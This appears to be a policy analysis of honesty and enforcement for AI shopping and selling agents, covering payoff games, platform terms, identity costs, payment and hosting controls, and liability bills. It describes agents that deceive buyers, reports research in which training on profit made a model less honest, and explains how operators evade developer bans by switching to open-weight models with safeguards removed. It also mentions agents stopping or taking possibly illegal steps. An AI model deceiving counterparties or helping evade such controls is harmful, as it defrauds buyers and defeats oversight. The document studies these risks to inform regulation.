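Without a sanction, A earns more from a deceptive agent whether B's agent is truthful (130 instead of 100) or deceptive (90 instead of 40). B faces the same choice, so both use deceptive agents and earn 90 each, when they could have earned 100 each with truthful ones. A developer that sold only truthful agents would lose customers in this market.

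A sanction of 40 makes honesty worthwhile only if the rival is also honest. Against a truthful B, A earns 100 by being truthful and 90 by deceiving. Against a deceptive B, A earns 40 by being truthful and 50 by deceiving. Mutual honesty and mutual deception are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other as well as on the penalty. A marketplace could help by announcing a date from which it will enforce the rule against everyone.

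At 60, A does better with a truthful agent in either case. Loyalty and the rule then no longer conflict, because even a henchman that cared only about A's profit would tell the truth. Below 60, a truthful agent may have to accept a loss on A's behalf, which is why a rule that only some agents follow is hard to sustain.

How much a user loses by having an honest agent depends on the market. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, an honest seller could lose most of its sales. But in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling experiments, an agent's refusal to mislead might have cost its user nothing, at least before the researchers trained the agents on profit.

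Buyers could also reward honesty if they could verify it. Suppose a sound jacket is worth 100 to buyers and a leaky one 40. If half the jackets on the market leak and buyers can't tell which, they pay the average, 70. A firm with 1,800 sound jackets and 200 leaky ones could use an agent that buyers know to be truthful. It would gain 30 on each sound jacket and lose 30 on each leaky one, for a net gain of 54,000 − 6,000 = 48,000. Binding the agent to honesty is therefore loyal to this firm, even though the firm will regret it each time it sells a leaky jacket.

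Hadfield and Koh point to a way for agents to verify each other directly. In theory, two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate even if they meet only once, for instance if each cooperates only when the other's code matches its own. This would be difficult with today's agents because developers rarely reveal their models, users want to keep their instructions private, and nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour by reading its billions of parameters. Certificates are a practical substitute, though they provide much less certainty.

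### When a rule protects only the platform

An agent has less reason to follow some rules. Suppose a marketplace's terms require visiting agents to recommend the first sponsored product that fits the request. A shopper's agent finds that the first sponsored jacket is 120 and that another seller has the same jacket for 95. Following the term would cost the shopper 25 and protect neither the other seller nor other shoppers. It would also work against Goodman's hope that independent agents will help people find the best deals and get past "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

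The lawyers' rules suggest a way to object without cheating. The D.C. Bar forbids lawyers to assist in fraud, but lets them help a client test in good faith what a law means and whether it is valid. Similarly, the agent could tell the shopper about both jackets and the term, and the shopper could decide whether to complain, buy elsewhere or openly challenge the term. The agent shouldn't pose as a human to get round the rule, because the marketplace couldn't respond to the challenge or correct a mistake.

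Leaving the decision to the agent alone would be unwise. The jacket firm could also call the duty to disclose defects self-serving, since disclosure saves the marketplace money on refunds. Many rules have mixed purposes. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, for example, involved both security and advertising income. An agent should therefore presume that a rule applies unless following it would mean deceiving or working against its own user. In that case, it can tell the user and stop. O'Keefe and colleagues would also consider letting an agent, in doubtful cases, take a step that might turn out to be illegal.

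Stopping does the user little harm if another shop sells the jacket. But on a platform that most sellers and shoppers depend on, stopping could cost the user far more than the 25, so users would need a court or regulator that can strike out an unfair term.

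## How easily could a determined operator evade each regime?

A determined operator could evade most of these regimes for far less than it earns by cheating. It can replace a developer's model within days, and a new account is easy to open unless the platform demands money or proof of identity. Access to ordinary payments and a person's legal identity are much harder to replace, so a ban works best when it applies to the person who gets paid. New liability bills would add some pressure, but the most prominent one covers hacking and leaves out false offers.

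### One operator and four bans

In a hypothetical case, an operator's agents offer leaky jackets to small shops as "fully waterproof". Each false offer gains the operator 200, and enforcers catch 5 per cent of those offers.

If a developer closes an operator's account, the operator can move to another developer, which might take a few days of rewriting and testing instructions. The new developer probably won't know about the closure, because developers share details of major operations but not of every dishonest merchant. If every developer refuses, the operator can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in such models. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on systems that nobody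 else controls.

An operator excluded from a marketplace can return under another person's or company's name, or sell somewhere else. Either way, it loses its ratings and any income the marketplace withholds. The marketplace could notice the return if the new account shares a bank account or address with the old one.

Striking an operator off a register matters only if counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and few refuse today. If more did, the operator would have to register a new company to get back on the register. The registrar would catch this only if it recorded the people behind each company and checked new applicants against the people behind companies it had removed.

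Finally, an authority refuses the operator a licence. The licence in the AI AGENT Act covers a single interface, so the operator could send its agents through an ordinary browser and lose only the guaranteed access. Under a stricter law, it would have to trade illegally, use a licensed firm as a front, or move to a country that requires no licence. Moving abroad would make the operator harder to sue, but the jackets and the payments for them would still have to cross the border, so customs officers and banks might notice.

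### How long a developer's ban keeps its force

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

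Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so the public scores may overstate open models' capabilities.

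A banned operator can switch to the open model at once, so none of these figures is a waiting time. From then on, its agents run on a model some months behind the best. If they earned 10,000 a month with the best closed model and would earn 9,500 with the open one, the ban costs the operator 500 a month.

For an operator that lies about jackets, even that is probably too high. Writing "fully waterproof" doesn't require any recent advance in AI, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a small model, Qwen3-8B, less honest just by training it on its bargaining profit. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the analyst firm RedMonk argues that what matters is whether a model is good enough for practical work, and thinks open models reached that level between April and July 2026. Switching to an open model may even save money, since Mozilla lists one that scored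 two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price.

A ban is more effective where the newest abilities matter, as they do in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking than in general ability. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A defender could use that time to fix flaws that the best closed models have found. Delay has no similar benefit against false offers, so a ban on the jacket seller works only for about as long as it takes the seller to switch models. The ban also leaves the developer unable to see what the seller is doing.

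### What a new identity has to cost

Exclusion from a marketplace deters an operator only if coming back is expensive. The cost of re-entry replaces the sanction s in the basic deterrence condition, so it has to exceed g / p, the amount an operator earns on average from an identity before the marketplace excludes it. For the jacket seller, g / p is 4,000. If the marketplace caught only 1 per cent of false offers, a new identity would have to cost more than 20,000.

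Recognising returning operators raises this cost. If a new identity costs 500 and the marketplace spots nine out of ten returning operators before they make a sale, an operator needs ten attempts on average to get back in. Those attempts cost 5,000 in total, which is enough to deter it.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what honest people lose when new identities are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn 0 each. If a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can take a new name at any time. Newcomers replace a fixed share of players, α, after each round.

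If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheat can avoid this punishment when names are free by returning as a newcomer. To deter this, established players can cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers cooperate with them. Newcomers put up with this because they will be established in the next round, but anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through it again. With α = 0.1, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings for this to work.

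In a large population where players seldom make mistakes, the average payoff per round is then

1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 if names were permanent. That is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.86 if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better as long as names are free. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a cost of cheap identities that players can't remove just by agreeing to be nicer.

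The problem is probably worse for AI agents than in the model. Agents can come and go much faster than people, which raises α unless each new agent inherits its operator's record. Cheating is also always detected in the model, and a marketplace that detects only one breach in 20 would need dues roughly 20 times as high.

### Deposits, probation and proof of identity

An entry fee of slightly more than 4,000 would deter the jacket seller, but it would also keep out an honest firm that expected to earn 3,000. Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee can be too high for some people and too low for others. In their example, poor players value money 100 times as much as rich ones do. The poor would gain only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation. But the fee has to be around 100 before the rich lose as much by paying it again as they gain by cheating once. A marketplace with both one-person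 shops and large firms has a similar problem.

A deposit is gentler than a fee because the honest newcomer gets it back. At 8 per cent annual interest, a deposit of 4,000 costs an honest firm 320 a year. But a firm that makes 500 honest sales a year and wrongly forfeits the deposit on one sale in 1,000 would lose an average of 2,000 a year, so it would need a good appeals process. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees on the open internet because a deposit requires a trusted authority to decide who forfeits it. A marketplace can already do this, though sellers may not trust it to be fair.

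Probation spreads the cost of entry over time. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers, who may have to accept lower prices, and traders of *Magic* playing cards, who have to send their cards first if they have no reputation. If an honest firm would earn 2,000 a month and probation halves this, the firm loses 4,000 in four months and never gets it back. Buyers receive at least some of that money through lower prices, whereas a slow registration form wastes the newcomer's time without benefiting anyone.

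AI agents weaken any probation that relies on patience, because they can build up many honest accounts at once for little more than the cost of running them, whereas a person has limited time. An operator might also skip probation by buying an established account. Friedman and Resnick cite theoretical work by Tadelis in which selling names also has a benefit, because owners who hope to sell behave well until they leave. For a marketplace, though, the price of a good account limits how much the threat of exclusion can deter misconduct.

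A better form of probation would hold a new seller's income until buyers have had time to find leaks, so the amount at stake would grow with sales. An honest seller would be paid late, which is a real burden for a small firm that has to buy stock, but a cheat could lose the money.

Verified identity costs an honest newcomer less money than any of these, but it requires paperwork and some loss of privacy, and it shuts out people who lack the right documents. It is hard to evade because a person has only one legal identity. Identifying operators by company is much less effective. If setting up a company costs 500, an operator can replace it eight times for 4,000, so a ban has to apply to the people who own and control it. Such bans may become harder to enforce. Hadfield and colleagues report that Delaware introduced a proposal in July 2026 for a new kind of legal entity called an "Artificial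 Intelligence Company". If agents could run such companies with little human effort, an operator could keep several in reserve.

Friedman and Resnick also propose a way to stop people from returning without revealing who they are. An intermediary would check a person's real identity and issue one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as a marketplace. They explain the cryptography with an envelope:

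1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with a real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter.
4. The applicant takes out the letter and uses it as proof that the pseudonym is genuine.

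The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one. It could still guess by watching which pseudonyms appear soon after an application, so applicants should wait before using theirs. In the model, this scheme restores nearly full cooperation without excluding poorer players.

The scheme could also address a weakness of voluntary registers, which is that cheats don't join. If most participants distrust anyone without a certified pseudonym, honest operators have good reason to get one, and not having one becomes a warning sign. But this only works if most operators have already joined. The certificates would also have to go to operators rather than agents, since one operator can create any number of agents.

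If a seller with a sealed pseudonym sold a shopper a leaky jacket, the marketplace could ban the seller for good, but nobody could look up the seller's name to recover the money. Hadfield and colleagues' pseudonyms, which a registry can trace back to a legal person, would make that possible but give sellers less privacy. They seem better for selling goods, while sealed pseudonyms suit forums where a ban is punishment enough. Neither kind prevents an operator from paying to use someone else's identity.

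### Payment and hosting

An operator that profits from false offers needs a way to receive money. Banks and card companies check who their customers are, and card payments can be reversed, so an excluded seller needs a new account in another name or a different kind of payment, most obviously cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues note that cryptocurrency lacks an identity layer, reversible transactions and oversight, and they worry that strict limits on agents' access to ordinary payments could push agents towards it.

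A jacket seller who evades the control by taking payment only in cryptocurrency loses sales. If only one buyer in ten would pay that way, the average gain from a false offer falls from 200 to 20. The control is much weaker when the buyers are themselves agents that hold cryptocurrency.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly authorises it. This could stop an agent from moving into unregulated finance on its own initiative, but a determined operator would give the authorisation or use an open-weight model without that training. Stricter identity checks across the whole economy would reach more operators, but Hadfield and colleagues expect these checks to be burdensome and hard to apply evenly.

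Hosting companies are another possible checkpoint, because the largest open models need more hardware than most operators own. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current leader, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Most people would have to rent these from a company that can ask for identification and close an account. Hadfield and colleagues mention that agents might have to show more than basic identification to rent AI chips.

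An operator can avoid the host by choosing a smaller model. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. That gap might hinder an attack on a company's network, but it is unlikely to matter for a jacket listing. A host that sees only computing traffic also can't tell an honest listing from a dishonest one. Controls on hosting are therefore useful for the most capable agents but poorly suited to preventing everyday dishonesty.

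### Making operators and developers liable

An operator can't escape the law just by blaming its agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and that contracts made by "electronic agents" can bind a business even if no human reviewed them. The law firm also cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. Regulators can also pursue deceptive practices. The jacket seller is therefore probably liable already, but finding it and making it pay is difficult.

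The law has a larger gap when agents hack, because computer-crime statutes generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act for this situation. The bill, which Graham (2026) covered on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, has not become law.

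MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
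- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

The operator provision would make it much harder to plead ignorance, since a prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone intended a break-in. The summary doesn't specify whose recklessness counts, which matters because software isn't reckless in the way a person is. A more workable test would be whether users deployed agents "in a reckless way", which is how Hawley has described the target, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

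None of this would apply to the jacket seller unless its agents also broke into someone's computer, for instance to alter a rival's listing. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, is broader in one respect. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring liability claims when those systems cause harm (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). But a false listing that the operator asked for is hardly a defect in the model.

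The best argument for making developers liable is that they have money and can change how their agents behave. An operator with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, however large the damages. But developers are trying to shift responsibility to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause divides liability between the provider and its customer, but if the customer is a company with no assets, the victim may get nothing.

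Developer liability is also much weaker with open-weight models. An operator can remove the reasonable safeguards a developer added before release. The best open model comes from a Chinese company, which an American court would find hard to reach. If the bill made American companies stop releasing open models, honest users who prefer an American model would lose more than a determined operator, who would lose very little because Ergo already trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's measure.

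Courts may decide some of these questions before Congress does. Dickinson Wright reports that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws over its agents' conduct, and that OpenAI is contesting the case. A bill's prospects in Congress are uncertain, partly because President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

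### The regimes compared

The costs in this table are estimates for an operator like the jacket seller. They would be higher for an operator that needed the most capable models or had a valuable reputation to protect.

| Regime | Enforcer | Sanction | Easiest way round | Cost of evasion | Harm to lawful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Developer | Loss of access to its models | Another developer or an open-weight model | A few days' work and perhaps a slightly weaker model | Mistaken refusals and bans |
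| Platform terms | Website or marketplace | Blocking, a closed account, withheld income | An account in another name, or an agent that hides what it is | Low by default, but above 4,000 with a large enough deposit | Blocks on honest agents, deposits, slow starts for newcomers |
| Register | Registrar, and counterparties that check it | Removal from the list | Acting without registration | Almost nothing while most counterparties accept unregistered agents | Paperwork and less privacy |
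| Certificate | Certifier, and customers that require it | Withdrawal of the certificate | A more lenient certifier, or changing the agent after the test | The fee for another assessment | Fees that weigh most on small firms |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | FTC | Loss of the agents' interface, and fines | An agent in the user's own browser | Loss of guaranteed access | Compliance costs and possibly a long wait |
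| Full licence | Public authority | A ban on the activity | Trading from abroad or behind a licensed firm | High if banks and platforms check licences, otherwise moderate | Delay, and less competition |
| Liability | Courts and attorneys general | Damages, fines and, for crimes, prison | A company without assets, or an operator nobody can trace | The price of a new company, plus the risk that a court looks behind it | Insurance and legal costs |
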